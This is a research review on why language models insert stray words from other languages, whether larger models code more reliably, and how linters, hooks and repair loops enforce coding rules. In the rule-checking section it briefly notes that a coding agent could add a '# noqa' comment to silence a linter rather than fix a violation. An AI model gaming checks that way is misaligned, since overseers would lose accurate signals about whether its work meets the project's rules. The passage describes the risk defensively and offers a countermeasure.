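At the standard setting, a token's probability is proportional to exp(scoreᵢ). The norm of the hidden state is the same for every token at a given step, so only the cosine and the norm of the token's embedding affect the ranking. The cosine depends on the context, but the embedding norm is fixed after training. A large embedding norm therefore raises a token's score in every context where the cosine is positive.

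Suppose that ‖h‖ is 50. A Hebrew token has a norm of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.30, and a Chinese token has a norm of 1.2 and a cosine of 0.27. Their scores are:

Hebrew: 50 × 1.0 × 0.30 = 15.0
Chinese: 50 × 1.2 × 0.27 = 16.2

The Chinese token points less closely in the direction of the hidden state, but it is exp(1.2) ≈ 3.3 times as probable.

Real models have this imbalance. If norms were unrelated to language, about 5% of the tokens in each group would be among the 5% with the largest norms. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens are in that top 5%, compared with 4.6% of Latin-script tokens and only 0.1% of tokens from other scripts. When Zhang and colleagues divided the scores by the norms at one confusion point, the wrong-language tokens dropped out of the top ten.

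### What the norms do not explain

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that norms account for only some of the errors. Norms can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, the kind an English-speaking programmer is most likely to notice, because both languages have many high-norm tokens.

The paper's figures give further reasons to doubt that high token norms explain the language mixing. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, no Chinese or Japanese token has a norm in the top 5%, yet the model still produced stray ones. In Qwen3-8B, Chinese and Japanese tokens are the most over-represented in the top 5%, but only 4.5% of its translations contained stray Chinese or Japanese characters, while 12.1% contained stray Latin letters. The English source text may have encouraged the Latin letters.

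The direction of the hidden state matters too. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) studied it with sparse autoencoders, which break the hidden state down into many separate directions, called features. Some features respond almost exclusively to one language. In five models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, the value of a Chinese feature rose over the last few tokens before an unexpected switch to Chinese. Subtracting that feature just before the switch made it less likely, while subtracting an English feature had little effect.

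This only partly covers the case that norms leave out. The team subtracted the feature in the final layer, just before the model scores the tokens, so a drop in Chinese output is not very surprising. The experiment doesn't explain why the feature rose.

The most likely cause is large amounts of Chinese training text, though nobody has tested this directly. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned five models on data that was nearly half Chinese, then gave them prompts whose answers should contain no Chinese. Three American models, Llama 3.1 8B and two of Google's Gemma models, included some in 0.5–1.2% of their answers, about as often as two Qwen models (0.7–1.0%).

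### Stray characters in answers to coding problems

In their coding test, Zhang and colleagues gave three models Python problems written in Arabic and Hebrew, repeating each prompt ten times. They counted a response as affected if it contained even one unintended Chinese or Japanese character. If a model's rate of affected responses is *p* and responses are independent, the chance of at least one affected response in 200 is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. For Qwen3-8B, with a rate of 1.5%, that chance is about 95%.

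| Model | Responses with stray characters | Chance of at least one in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.50% | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.38% | 53% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.12% | 21% |

A fault that looks negligible in a benchmark can therefore show up repeatedly for someone who uses the model every day. But if stray characters cluster in certain requests, as rule violations do, many users will never see one and a few will see them often.

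The rates are also less precise than they look. They are all consistent with 1,600 responses per model, which would make the counts 24, 6 and 2. Qwen3-8B is clearly worse than Qwen3-30B, but the gap between GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B could easily be chance.

The paper doesn't report whether the characters appeared in comments, strings, explanations or the model's reasoning. According to the text, the models reasoned before answering, but according to the table's caption, they did not. English prompts may well produce lower rates, because the model then writes in a language that is far more common in its training data.

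### Is size the cause?

Qwen3-30B's advantage over Qwen3-8B on coding problems suggests that larger models mix languages less. But Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than Qwen3-8B does, so even this comparison is not purely about size. The translation test gives a more complicated picture:

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
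| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.92% | 4.68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.04% | 1.24% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |

Qwen3-235B put Chinese or Japanese characters into its translations more than twice as often as Qwen3-30B did, and Gemma 3 12B did so less often than either. GPT-5-nano, a small model, produced fewer such characters than GPT-5-Chat. On INCLUDE, a set of knowledge questions in several languages, Qwen3-30B had a higher error rate (2.21%) than the smaller Qwen3-8B (1.67%), and Gemma 3 12B had no errors.

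Deng and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by fine-tuning a smaller and a larger model from the same family on the same data. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 2, with two amounts of data each. The larger model switched to Chinese slightly more often in all four comparisons. For example, the rate with the larger dataset was 0.96% for Qwen3-8B and 0.81% for Qwen3-1.7B. But the larger Gemma 2 model switched to Korean and Russian much less often than the smaller one.

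The leading commercial models in the table rarely mix languages, which may be why people associate the problem with small open models. Size may explain the difference, but the commercial developers may also have trained their models more carefully or filtered the output. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether any of the commercial models used a filter.

### How reasoning training adds to the problem

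To train models to reason before answering, developers often have them attempt problems and reward them when a program confirms that the final answer is correct. This reward does not depend on the language of the reasoning.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, compared models from different stages of training on 500 mathematics problems. Given the problems in Chinese, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had not been trained as a reasoning model, switched languages in 9% of its responses. QwQ-32B-Preview, a Qwen model that had, switched in 77%. In a smaller model, mixing increased step by step during training. With English prompts, however, QwQ-32B-Preview switched in only 0.6% of its responses.

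DeepSeek's models fit this account less well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained to reason with no reward for staying in one language, but it mixed languages in 11% of its responses to Chinese problems, only slightly more than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 (8%). DeepSeek-R1, which had that reward, mixed them in 27%. This contradicts DeepSeek's own report, and Li and colleagues suspect the results differ because they had the models always pick the most probable token.

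Models mix languages mostly in their reasoning. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested models in 15 languages and found that final answers mostly stayed in the language of the prompt. Mixing in the reasoning was most common when the prompt was in a language other than English or Chinese. It increased with difficulty and was more common in technical subjects, although computer science had less of it than college mathematics or physics.

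Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, also increased language mixing. DeepSeek made its small reasoning models this way. Wang and colleagues measured mixing by entropy, which is zero when every line is in the same language. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.07 and the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.23. Size made little difference among the distilled models. On high-school computer science questions, the 70B model scored 0.15 and a 7B model scored 0.19.

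### Does mixing help a model reason?

DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for staying in one language slightly reduced its performance, which suggests that mixing might be useful. Li and colleagues tested this by blocking English words while QwQ-32B-Preview solved mathematics problems in Chinese, and its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. They also trained a small classifier to predict when a switch would help, and guiding the model with it raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

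The same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese university entrance exam. Li and colleagues conclude that switching to English generally helps the model but hurts it on problems it can solve better in Chinese.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that which language a model reasons in matters more than whether it mixes languages. When they forced three models to reason about Hindi puzzles in Latin script, which in practice mostly means English, accuracy rose by 44% to 115% in relative terms. Restricting the models to Hindi's own script gave the worst results. Allowing both Latin and Chinese scripts was no better than allowing only one of them.

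Blocking tokens is also a crude test because it removes technical terms and stock phrases such as "wait", which the model may have learned to use when it checks its work. Part of the 5.6-point loss could therefore come from the blocking itself rather than from the loss of language mixing. In any case, the evidence for a benefit concerns reasoning, not finished English comments, where a Chinese word doesn't help the reader.

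### Direct measurements in comments and strings

In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters fill in missing comments in real source files. Native speakers then examined all 12,500 results, 2,500 for each of five languages. They counted a comment as wrong-language only if most or a significant part of it was in the wrong language.

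| Language of the file's comments | Comments in the wrong language |
|---|---|
| Dutch | 88 (3.5%) |
| Polish | 23 (0.9%) |
| Chinese | 16 (0.6%) |
| Greek | 2 (0.1%) |
| English | 1 (0.04%) |

These small models almost never left English once they had started in it. The rates for the other languages would have been far higher if Katzy and colleagues hadn't given each model the first three tokens of the original comment. Without those tokens, nearly all the comments came out in English. The researchers attribute the high Dutch rate to the language's similarity to English. Their definition would miss a single stray word, and the models are older ones without chat or reasoning training, so the study doesn't rule out the kind of intrusion that users report.

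Larger models also mix languages in comments. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (Afrin, Midolo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 on programming tasks written in Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. When Claude commented its Python code for Chinese prompts, about half of the programs had comments in Chinese, a third in English and the rest in both. For Hindi prompts, 97% had comments in English only. The main prompts apparently didn't specify a language for comments, so these results show the models' defaults rather than failures to follow instructions.

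In a smaller test, Afrin and colleagues explicitly asked the three models for Italian but told them to keep the function's signature (its name and parameters) in English. All the comments were in Italian, but GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 sometimes translated the signature too. Any other code that calls the function by its original name would then fail.

### Newer models

Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and three open models with 32 billion parameters on prompts that mixed Korean and English. They checked answers to Korean questions containing English phrases for text in languages absent from the prompt, such as Japanese or Russian. On average, 5.4% of cases contained whole sentences in such languages and 2.5% contained stray characters. These figures exclude Chinese, the most familiar kind of intrusion, because Korean writing can include Chinese characters.

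Such intrusions were much more common in models that had been further trained to follow instructions and human preferences (alignment tuning) than in their base versions. This is further evidence that later training can make language confusion worse.

Models also often chose the wrong language for the whole answer. When an English question contained Chinese phrases, GPT-5.1 replied in English only 8.8% of the time. With Korean phrases, models were more likely to answer in the language of the prompt's last word. A programmer who ends an English request with a Chinese error message could well get a reply in Chinese for the same reason.

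### Which remedies work?

Naming the output language in the prompt is the easiest remedy, and it works well for the overall language of a reply. All five models in Oh and colleagues' study almost always answered in the right language when the prompt specified it. But their measure ignored isolated words, so this result doesn't show that naming the language prevents stray characters.

A general warning in the prompt does little to prevent language mixing. When Zhang and colleagues added a prompt that described language confusion and gave a corrected example, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, had the same small effect. This fits the earlier finding that the wrong token is often the most probable one.

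The proposed remedy, the Language Confusion Gate, reduced the rate to 0.1%. The gate is a small neural network that reads the model's hidden state at each step and predicts which groups of scripts are acceptable next. The software then blocks candidate tokens from the groups the gate rejects. To train the gate, the team divided the model's scores by the token norms and used the scripts of the highest-ranked tokens as the correct answers.

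On the coding problems, the gate cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 1.50% to 0.06%. The share of problems solved on the first attempt changed little, from 67.9% to 67.2%. However, the gate rejected English tokens in 13% of the cases where human reviewers had approved Qwen3-8B's use of English in a translation. It can't distinguish Spanish from English, because both use Latin script, and it never blocks scripts such as Cyrillic or Korean. The published translation tests didn't include English as a target language, so the gate's effect on stray Chinese in English text is unknown.

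A retrained model needs no extra software when it runs, but some retraining methods reduce its accuracy. ORPO, which trains a model to prefer answers in one language over mixed-language ones, lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on INCLUDE from 61.4% to 57.3%. *TLPO* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning with Chinese as the target language lowered the average score on a set of general tests from 59.3 to 49.1. The paper's own method, which adjusts the model token by token, left the average unchanged.

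SASFT, the method that Deng and colleagues developed, builds on their finding about features. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty whenever a feature for an unwanted language exceeds its usual value α:

penalty = max(0, feature value − α)

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this more than halved unexpected switches in 23 of 30 cases, mostly with little effect on general tests. Chinese was the hardest to suppress, accounting for five of the seven exceptions. For Qwen3-8B, switches to Chinese fell by only 26% to 31%.

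Researchers can also use the same features to correct a model while it is running. In the Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. When the team suppressed a strongly active Chinese-language feature, the model answered in English. This is only one example, but the team has released the tools for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, so others can test the approach on code.

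Most people who run a small model won't want to retrain it or change how it picks tokens. If a project's code should contain only English, they can instead use a short script to reject any change that contains Chinese characters, with exceptions for files such as translations. The script would miss a comment in Dutch, which uses the same alphabet as English.

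## Are larger models more reliable at programming tasks?

Larger models usually write working code more often than smaller models from the same family, and they tend to follow more of the coding rules they are given. But a newer small model can beat an older one several times its size, and on some narrow tasks size makes little difference. Parameter count is therefore a poor way to choose between models from different families.

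### What else changes with size

A name such as Qwen3-8B gives the model's approximate number of parameters, here 8 billion. More parameters let a model store more of what it sees in training. But models of different sizes often differ in other ways too, such as how much code they trained on, which generation they belong to, or whether they reason before answering. People also tend to quantize the models they run on their own hardware.

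*Safe by Accident* (2026), a study of code written by language models, tested both local models and models reached through online services. The online models were mostly larger and newer and reasoned by default, while three of the local ones were quantized to four bits, so the study did not attribute the gap between the two groups to any one cause. It tested some factors separately, for example by running Gemma 4 with reasoning switched off and one 7B Qwen model at two levels of precision.

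The best way to isolate the effect of size is to compare models that one developer released together in several sizes, since they usually share training data and methods, but complete sets are scarce. *Doc2CI* (Ghaleb, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models, and only the Qwen2.5 family had both a general and a code-specialized version at 7B, 14B and 32B. Covering the same range with Google's Gemma models required combining two generations.

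Some models also have two parameter counts. In a dense model, every parameter helps compute every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 25.2 billion parameters in total, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token, according to *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026). All 25.2 billion take up memory, about 50 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each, because the next token may need any of the experts. The computation per token is closer to that of a dense 4B model.

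Neither total nor active parameter count predicts quality well. *PerfCodeBench* (2026) tests whether models can make code run faster. On all five of its reported measures, this model scored within three points of the dense Gemma 4 31B, which uses about eight times as many parameters per token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about a third as many total parameters as the older DeepSeek-V4-Pro and activates at most a third as many. Wang, Sun and colleagues still found that it solved 65% of one set of contest problems, compared with 54% for V4-Pro (*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, 2026).

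### Several sizes of one family

Wang and colleagues also tested three open-weight families in several sizes, with reasoning switched off and the same prompts for all. The models solved 175 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 217 function-writing tasks from Code2Bench:

| Family | Size | LiveCodeBench | Code2Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 18.9% | 21.2% |
| | 12B | 25.7% | 28.6% |
| | 27B | 30.3% | 30.9% |
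| Ministral 3 | 3B | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| | 8B | 29.1% | 28.6% |
| | 14B | 32.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 24.6% | 24.9% |
| | 8B | 24.6% | 24.9% |
| | 14B | 28.0% | 32.3% |
| | 32B | 27.4% | 29.5% |

Gemma and Ministral improved with every increase in size, but Qwen3's 8B model was no better than its 4B, and its 32B was slightly worse than its 14B. Many of these differences are too small to interpret. Qwen3-32B solved only one fewer LiveCodeBench problem than Qwen3-14B, and a score near 28% on 175 problems has a margin of error of almost seven points. Gemma's 11-point rise from 4B to 27B is much harder to attribute to chance.

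Qwen3-32B's weak result may also come from its training. Wang and colleagues point out that Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models up to 14B by distillation from stronger models but used a separate four-stage process for the 32B. A comparison within one family can therefore reflect differences in training as well as size.

Switching off reasoning can hide a larger model's advantage. In *S0 Tuning* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B scored 32.1% without written reasoning, while the smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 48.8%. After light tuning, the 9B model reached 76.1% and the 4B about 72%. The paper attributes the 9B model's lower initial score to its greater dependence on reasoning.

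Size may matter more in less common programming languages. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, gave six models 1,651 programming problems in five languages, with five attempts at each. The table shows the share of attempts that passed all the tests for the three Qwen2.5 models:

| Language | Coder 7B | Coder 14B | General 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36% | 44% | 38% |
| C++ | 34% | 42% | 35% |
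| Java | 36% | 43% | 35% |
| C | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| Rust | 25% | 34% | 24% |

The 14B code model's pass rate was seven to nine percentage points higher than the 7B's in every language. The gap in percentage points was only slightly wider in Rust than in the other languages, but in relative terms the 14B model passed 22% more often in Python and 36% more often in Rust. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that Rust is harder for small models to learn because training data contains fewer examples of it.

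Rust programs from the two code models failed to compile about equally often (31% and 29%), though that explanation would lead us to expect more failures from the 7B model. The larger model did better mainly because its programs crashed less often while running, in 7% of attempts instead of 13%.

According to the paper's text, the 7B model did worst in every language, but in its table the general 14B model did slightly worse in Java, C and Rust. Extra training on code therefore helped about as much as doubling the number of parameters.

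Ghaleb studied a different kind of programming task, writing configuration files that tell an online service how to build and test a project after each change. The 16 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, worked from 3,363 descriptions taken from the documentation of four such services. All the open-weight models ran at four-bit precision, so quantization did not vary. Researchers then read 385 of the files and judged whether each would work with at most trivial edits:

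| Group | Usable files | Files that fit the service's format |
|---|---|---|
| Small (7–8B) | 34.7% | 67.7% |
| Medium (9–15B) | 40.0% | 63.2% |
| Large (over 15B) | 46.9% | 79.3% |

The usable share rises steadily with model size, but the sample is small. The percentages correspond to 42 of 121 files for the small models and 45 of 96 for the large ones, so the 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points. The second column is much more precise because it comes from an automatic check of every file. It falls for the medium group because that group includes some weak Gemma models. The groups also mix model families, so these averages don't isolate the effect of size.

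The large models also made different mistakes. Only 7.7% of the problems in their files were format errors, compared with 12.8% for the small models. They more often misread the task or added something extra in a valid file, although the prompt prohibited unneeded directives. These figures are shares of all problems, so the share of one kind can rise just because another falls. Still, a larger model's mistakes may be harder to catch with an automatic check.

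### Newer against larger

Models of the same size can perform very differently. With reasoning off, Qwen3.5-27B solved 46.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems and Qwen3.8-27B solved 58.3%, according to Wang and colleagues. Both did far better than the older and slightly larger Qwen3-32B, which solved 27.4%. No increase in size within a family produced nearly as large a gain.

On Code2Bench, though, the two newer models scored almost the same (34.1% and 34.6%), only about two points above Qwen3-14B. One possible reason is that the problems in both tests date from 2025, so later models may have seen some of them in training, and the contest problems are probably more widely discussed. Code2Bench may also have a low ceiling, since even GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading commercial model, solved only 36.9% of its tasks, compared with 65.7% on LiveCodeBench.

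Google reports similar progress for Gemma. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the E2B model has a tenth of the parameters of Gemma 3 27B but roughly matches it across a set of general benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, Google reports scores of 29.1% for Gemma 3 27B and 80.0% for Gemma 4 31B. The older model did not reason before answering and the newer one can, so the gain probably comes from both a better model and reasoning.

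### Filling in missing code

Completing a line as the programmer types, the best-known kind of coding assistance, depends much less on model size. *SynConfRoute* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested 29 code models on filling gaps in existing programs, with the code before and after each gap in view. In the easier test, the gap is a single line of Python. The harder test, SAFIM, uses contest programs with conditions and loops, blocks of an algorithm, or library calls removed.

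| Python test | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 64.7% | 64.8% | 72.3% |
| SAFIM: conditions and loops | 0.7% | 15.3% | 46.1% |
| SAFIM: algorithm blocks | 23.1% | 32.7% | 41.7% |
| SAFIM: library calls | 26.0% | 58.6% | 67.4% |

On single lines, the 3B model matched the 32B and beat the 7B, which scored 54.0%. The gap remained at full precision, so quantization doesn't explain the 7B's poor result, and the paper gives no other cause. Training for the task mattered a great deal, as Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80B model trained to work as an agent, scored only 41.1%.

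The tie between the 3B and 32B models depends on the prompt. With four worked examples, the 32B rose to 68.6%. A single example lowered the 3B to 56.8%, often because it copied the example's indentation. Indentation errors also made the 480B model fail some simple return statements that the 3B got right. The 480B indented them by eight spaces instead of four, so the test partly measures formatting.

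The 32B model tied with a model one-tenth its size on the single-line test, but on SAFIM it led in eight of nine comparisons across Python, Java and C++, often by a wide margin. A developer who ran only the single-line test would miss this advantage.

The 3B model solved 64.7% of single-line tasks when quantized to four bits, about the same as at 16 bits (64.4%), but it solved none at two bits. The four-bit result may not hold for longer programs, because quantization made wrong-language code more common in them.

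### Secure code

In a security test, a smaller and a larger model again appeared to tie. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write secure code for tasks from CyberNative, a collection of prompts that tend to produce vulnerabilities. Averaged over C++, Java and Python, about 31% of Qwen3-8B's answers were safe, compared with 30% of Qwen3-14B's.

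Some of these prompts explicitly ask for something dangerous, such as copying text with `strcpy` into a space too small to hold it. A model that does as it is told writes unsafe code, so the score partly measures a willingness to override the user. The test also ignores whether the program works. On CWEval, whose 119 tasks have tests for both security and function, the larger models did better. The table shows the share of tasks for which at least one of ten attempts passed both:

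| Model | No mention of security | Asked for secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.9% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.4% | 87.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.5% | 79.0% |

The last model in each family is also newer, so sizes can be compared within a generation only from 8B to 14B and from 4B to 12B. Asking for security did nothing for the 4B model but raised the others' scores by 9 to 18 points. A small model may lack the knowledge that such a general request is meant to draw on.

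### Size and explicit rules

The clearest evidence on rule-following comes from CIFE, by Gunnu and colleagues. It includes four versions of IBM's Granite model that change one thing at a time:

| Model | What changed | All-rules rate | Correct and every rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1-2B | | 17.7% | 5.5% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | four times the size | 30.9% | 11.7% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | newer version | 39.3% | 15.2% |
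| Granite-3.3-8B with reasoning | reasoning | 44.9% | 20.0% |

Quadrupling the model's size raised the rate at which it followed all the rules by 13 percentage points. Moving to the newer version and using reasoning together raised it by another 14 points with no increase in parameters. The gains might differ if these changes were made in another order, since reasoning could help a 2B model less than an 8B one.

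The choice of model family mattered even more. Qwen3-8B satisfied every rule in 63.8% of tasks, about 24 points more than Granite-3.3-8B did without reasoning. It also beat Llama-3.3-70B (58.6%), a model nearly nine times its size. Qwen3-8B can reason before answering, which might explain some of its lead, but the paper does not say whether it did so here. The smaller model was apparently no better than Llama at programming, since Qwen3-8B succeeded on 31.0% of tasks and Llama on 30.5% when the code also had to be correct.

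Gunnu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can outweigh size, citing o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so the comparison can't support the claim. The Granite results are better evidence that reasoning helps, though they show a smaller effect.

In a related test, Wang and colleagues measured how well models of different sizes use detailed instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a step-by-step plan for each LiveCodeBench problem, and smaller models turned the plans into code. Gemma 3 27B improved by 22 points (from 30.3% to 52.0%), but Gemma 3 4B improved by only 7 (from 18.9% to 26.1%). Size alone can't explain Gemma 3 4B's small gain, because Qwen3-4B doubled its score, from 24.6% to 50.1%.

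Using the same plans as GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B solved 71.0% of the problems, slightly more than the 66.9% GPT-5.6 Sol solved when it wrote both the plan and the code. Much of the leading model's advantage on these problems evidently came from choosing the method rather than writing the code. All the models ran with reasoning off, and turning it on could reduce the benefit of using another model's plan.

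### Running the same test again

Reliability can also mean getting the same result each time. A difference in scores between a larger and a smaller model means little if it is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a study of 60,000 agent runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Some variation remained even when models were set to always pick the most probable token.

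The gap between model sizes can be large. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) repeated a LiveCodeBench test three times, using a method that chooses among several attempts. A "nano" model scored 46.1% to 46.7%, and a "mini" model scored 64.9% to 65.8%. Among leading agents, the differences can be tiny. In *EvoWeb* (2026), where agents extend web applications over ten requests, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, while each model's score varied by about 0.025 between runs. Claude Fable 5's score varied by only 0.004, though three runs give a rough estimate of this variation at best.

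Stronger models often look steadier, but part of this is arithmetic. In *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a Gemini model solved 93.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. A Qwen coding model solved 82.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.0. If each problem were an independent draw with success probability *p*, the standard deviation of the score would be:

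√(*p*(1 − *p*) / 164)

The formula gives a variation of 1.9 points for Gemini and 3.0 for Qwen. Both models' scores varied less than that, probably because each model solves some problems every time and others never. But under the formula, Qwen's scores would vary about one and a half times as much as Gemini's, which accounts for much of the observed difference in variation.

An agent can score consistently while working differently each time. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) measured how much agents' runs differed in number of steps, commands and final code. Agents that took a consistent number of steps were hardly more likely to run the same commands, and no more likely to produce the same patch. Gemini's patches were quite similar across runs, partly because it got stuck repeating commands.

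### What a small model can do now

A 3B model completes single lines well enough for many developers. In Thangarajah and colleagues' tests, it needed about 2 GB of memory, answered in 0.15 seconds and kept the code on the developer's own machine. They also built a system that passed a request to the 480B model if the small model's confidence was low or its code did not parse. This system solved 78.9% of the single-line tasks, more than the 480B model alone (71.5%), and handled 58% of requests locally.

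Small models can also write short functions well if they get several tries. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) tested models with fewer than 5 billion parameters by having them write ten versions of a Java function and training other small models to pick the best. In four of five families, this beat the family's largest model, which got only one attempt. The hardware cost about $1,000 instead of $17,000. The judges had trained on other problems from the same benchmarks, so a company's own code might be harder for them to judge.

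Small models can also do well on narrow checking tasks. Xu and colleagues trained a 0.6B Qwen model to recognize unsafe code, and it classified 95.5% of CyberNative samples correctly, compared with 57.5% for GPT-5.5, which had no such training. Some of that gap may come from the small model having learned the style of one dataset.

Without special training, a model may need to be larger to handle programming tasks reliably. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), models judged whether restructured code still compiled and behaved as before. Gemma 4 31B was right in 96.5% of cases, ahead of GPT-5.4's first run. Llama 3.2 3B got none right, partly because it did not answer in the required format.

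Mid-sized models can answer questions about a codebase if another program finds the relevant files first. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding*, Nobile, Adelmann and Sadr (2026) tested seven models on 100 questions about a scientific C++ library. A 9B model received the highest average score from a judge model, 0.795 out of 1. A larger model helped by preparing explanations of the code in advance, and the test did not involve writing code.

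Small models are riskier to use for changes to a whole project. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) compared two Gemma 4 models as coding agents, the small E4B and the 31B. E4B produced text 2.8 times as fast, but the paper reports that it did worse even on 24 tasks chosen to be easy. Two versions of the 31B agent solved 16 and 19 of them. E4B had enough time, and typically stopped by itself after about ten tool calls, well within the limits.

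## What makes rule-following more reliable?

The most dependable method is to check the finished code with a program and have the model fix any violations it reports. This works only for rules that a program can check. Restricting which tokens the model may write can guarantee valid syntax, but it can also make the code less likely to work. Training also helps, though trained models still break many rules. Wording the rules more clearly and having the model reason before answering help some models, but neither guarantees that they follow the rules.

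### Checking the finished code

Text files are only one way to give a coding agent rules. Abubakar, Treude and Baltes studied 2,853 GitHub repositories and identified eight ways to configure these agents, from static text to executable programs. A program applies its rule every time it runs, regardless of what the model was likely to write.

The simplest such program is a formatter, which corrects the layout even if the model broke the rules. But formatters don't fix everything. Black, a popular Python formatter, doesn't break up long comments, so it would not have shortened the license notices that may have caused many of the line-length violations in StyleMBPP.

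Formatters also leave names alone, because renaming a function can break code elsewhere. For naming rules, a linter can find the breach and the model can fix it. Suppose an agent writes the earlier median function, `middleValue`, in a project that requires snake_case. A hook runs the linter Ruff whenever the agent saves a file, and Ruff reports:

```
median.py:3:5: N802 Function name `middleValue` should be lowercase
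```

The hook rejects the change and returns this line to the agent, which renames the function:

```python
def middle_value(numbers):
```

Ruff now accepts the name. The hook then runs the project's tests, which fail because they still call `middleValue`. The agent updates those calls, and the tests pass.

However, the check doesn't fully enforce the rule. Ruff looks only for capital letters, so `middlevalue` would have passed too, although it isn't snake_case. The agent could also have added the comment `# noqa`, which switches the linter off for that line. A project can have the hook reject new `# noqa` comments, but catching `middlevalue` requires a tool that recognizes English words.

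### How much feedback can fix

One message is sometimes enough to get a model to follow a rule, as it was with GPT-5.3-Codex and the required checks in the study of AI contribution rules. Violations of rules about the code itself are harder to fix, as MultiCodeIF's results show.

For *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following*, the team gave two models up to four chances to correct each failed answer. Each repair prompt contained the original task, the previous code and the unmet rule, and asked for new code. The table shows the share of tasks in which the code satisfied its rule:

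| Stage | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| After 1 repair round | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| After 2 | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| After 3 | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| After 4 | 83.4% | 78.6% |

In the first round, both models fixed about 22% of their failed answers. By the fourth, they fixed only about 5% of the remaining failures, so further rounds would probably have achieved little. Claude still broke the rule in one task out of six.

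The prompt named the rule but not the line that broke it. A linter's message is more specific, so it might lead to more repairs, but the experiment did not test this. It also had no run in which the models tried again without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra attempts.

Some of the gain may not be real. For rules that GPT-4-Turbo judged, each new attempt gave it another chance to accept a bad answer. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, and its errors are independent, an answer that stays bad through four repair rounds has a 19% chance of passing at some point (1 − 0.95⁴). The benchmark also doesn't test whether the code works, so a repair that broke the program would still count as a success.

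### Turning a rules file into checks

Linters cover common rules, but rules files also contain many that are specific to one project. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that generates checks for them. ContextCov splits the rules file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one. If "Use pytest" appears under "Backend" and "Testing", a language model rewrites it as a rule about backend tests only. ContextCov then assigns the rule to one of four groups:

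- **Commands:** a small wrapper intercepts programs such as `npm` and blocks forbidden uses before they run.
- **Source code:** a check searches the syntax tree for forbidden patterns.
- **Project structure:** a check follows the imports between files and looks for forbidden connections or misplaced files.
- **Design principles:** a judge model reads the change and can issue a warning, but can't block anything.

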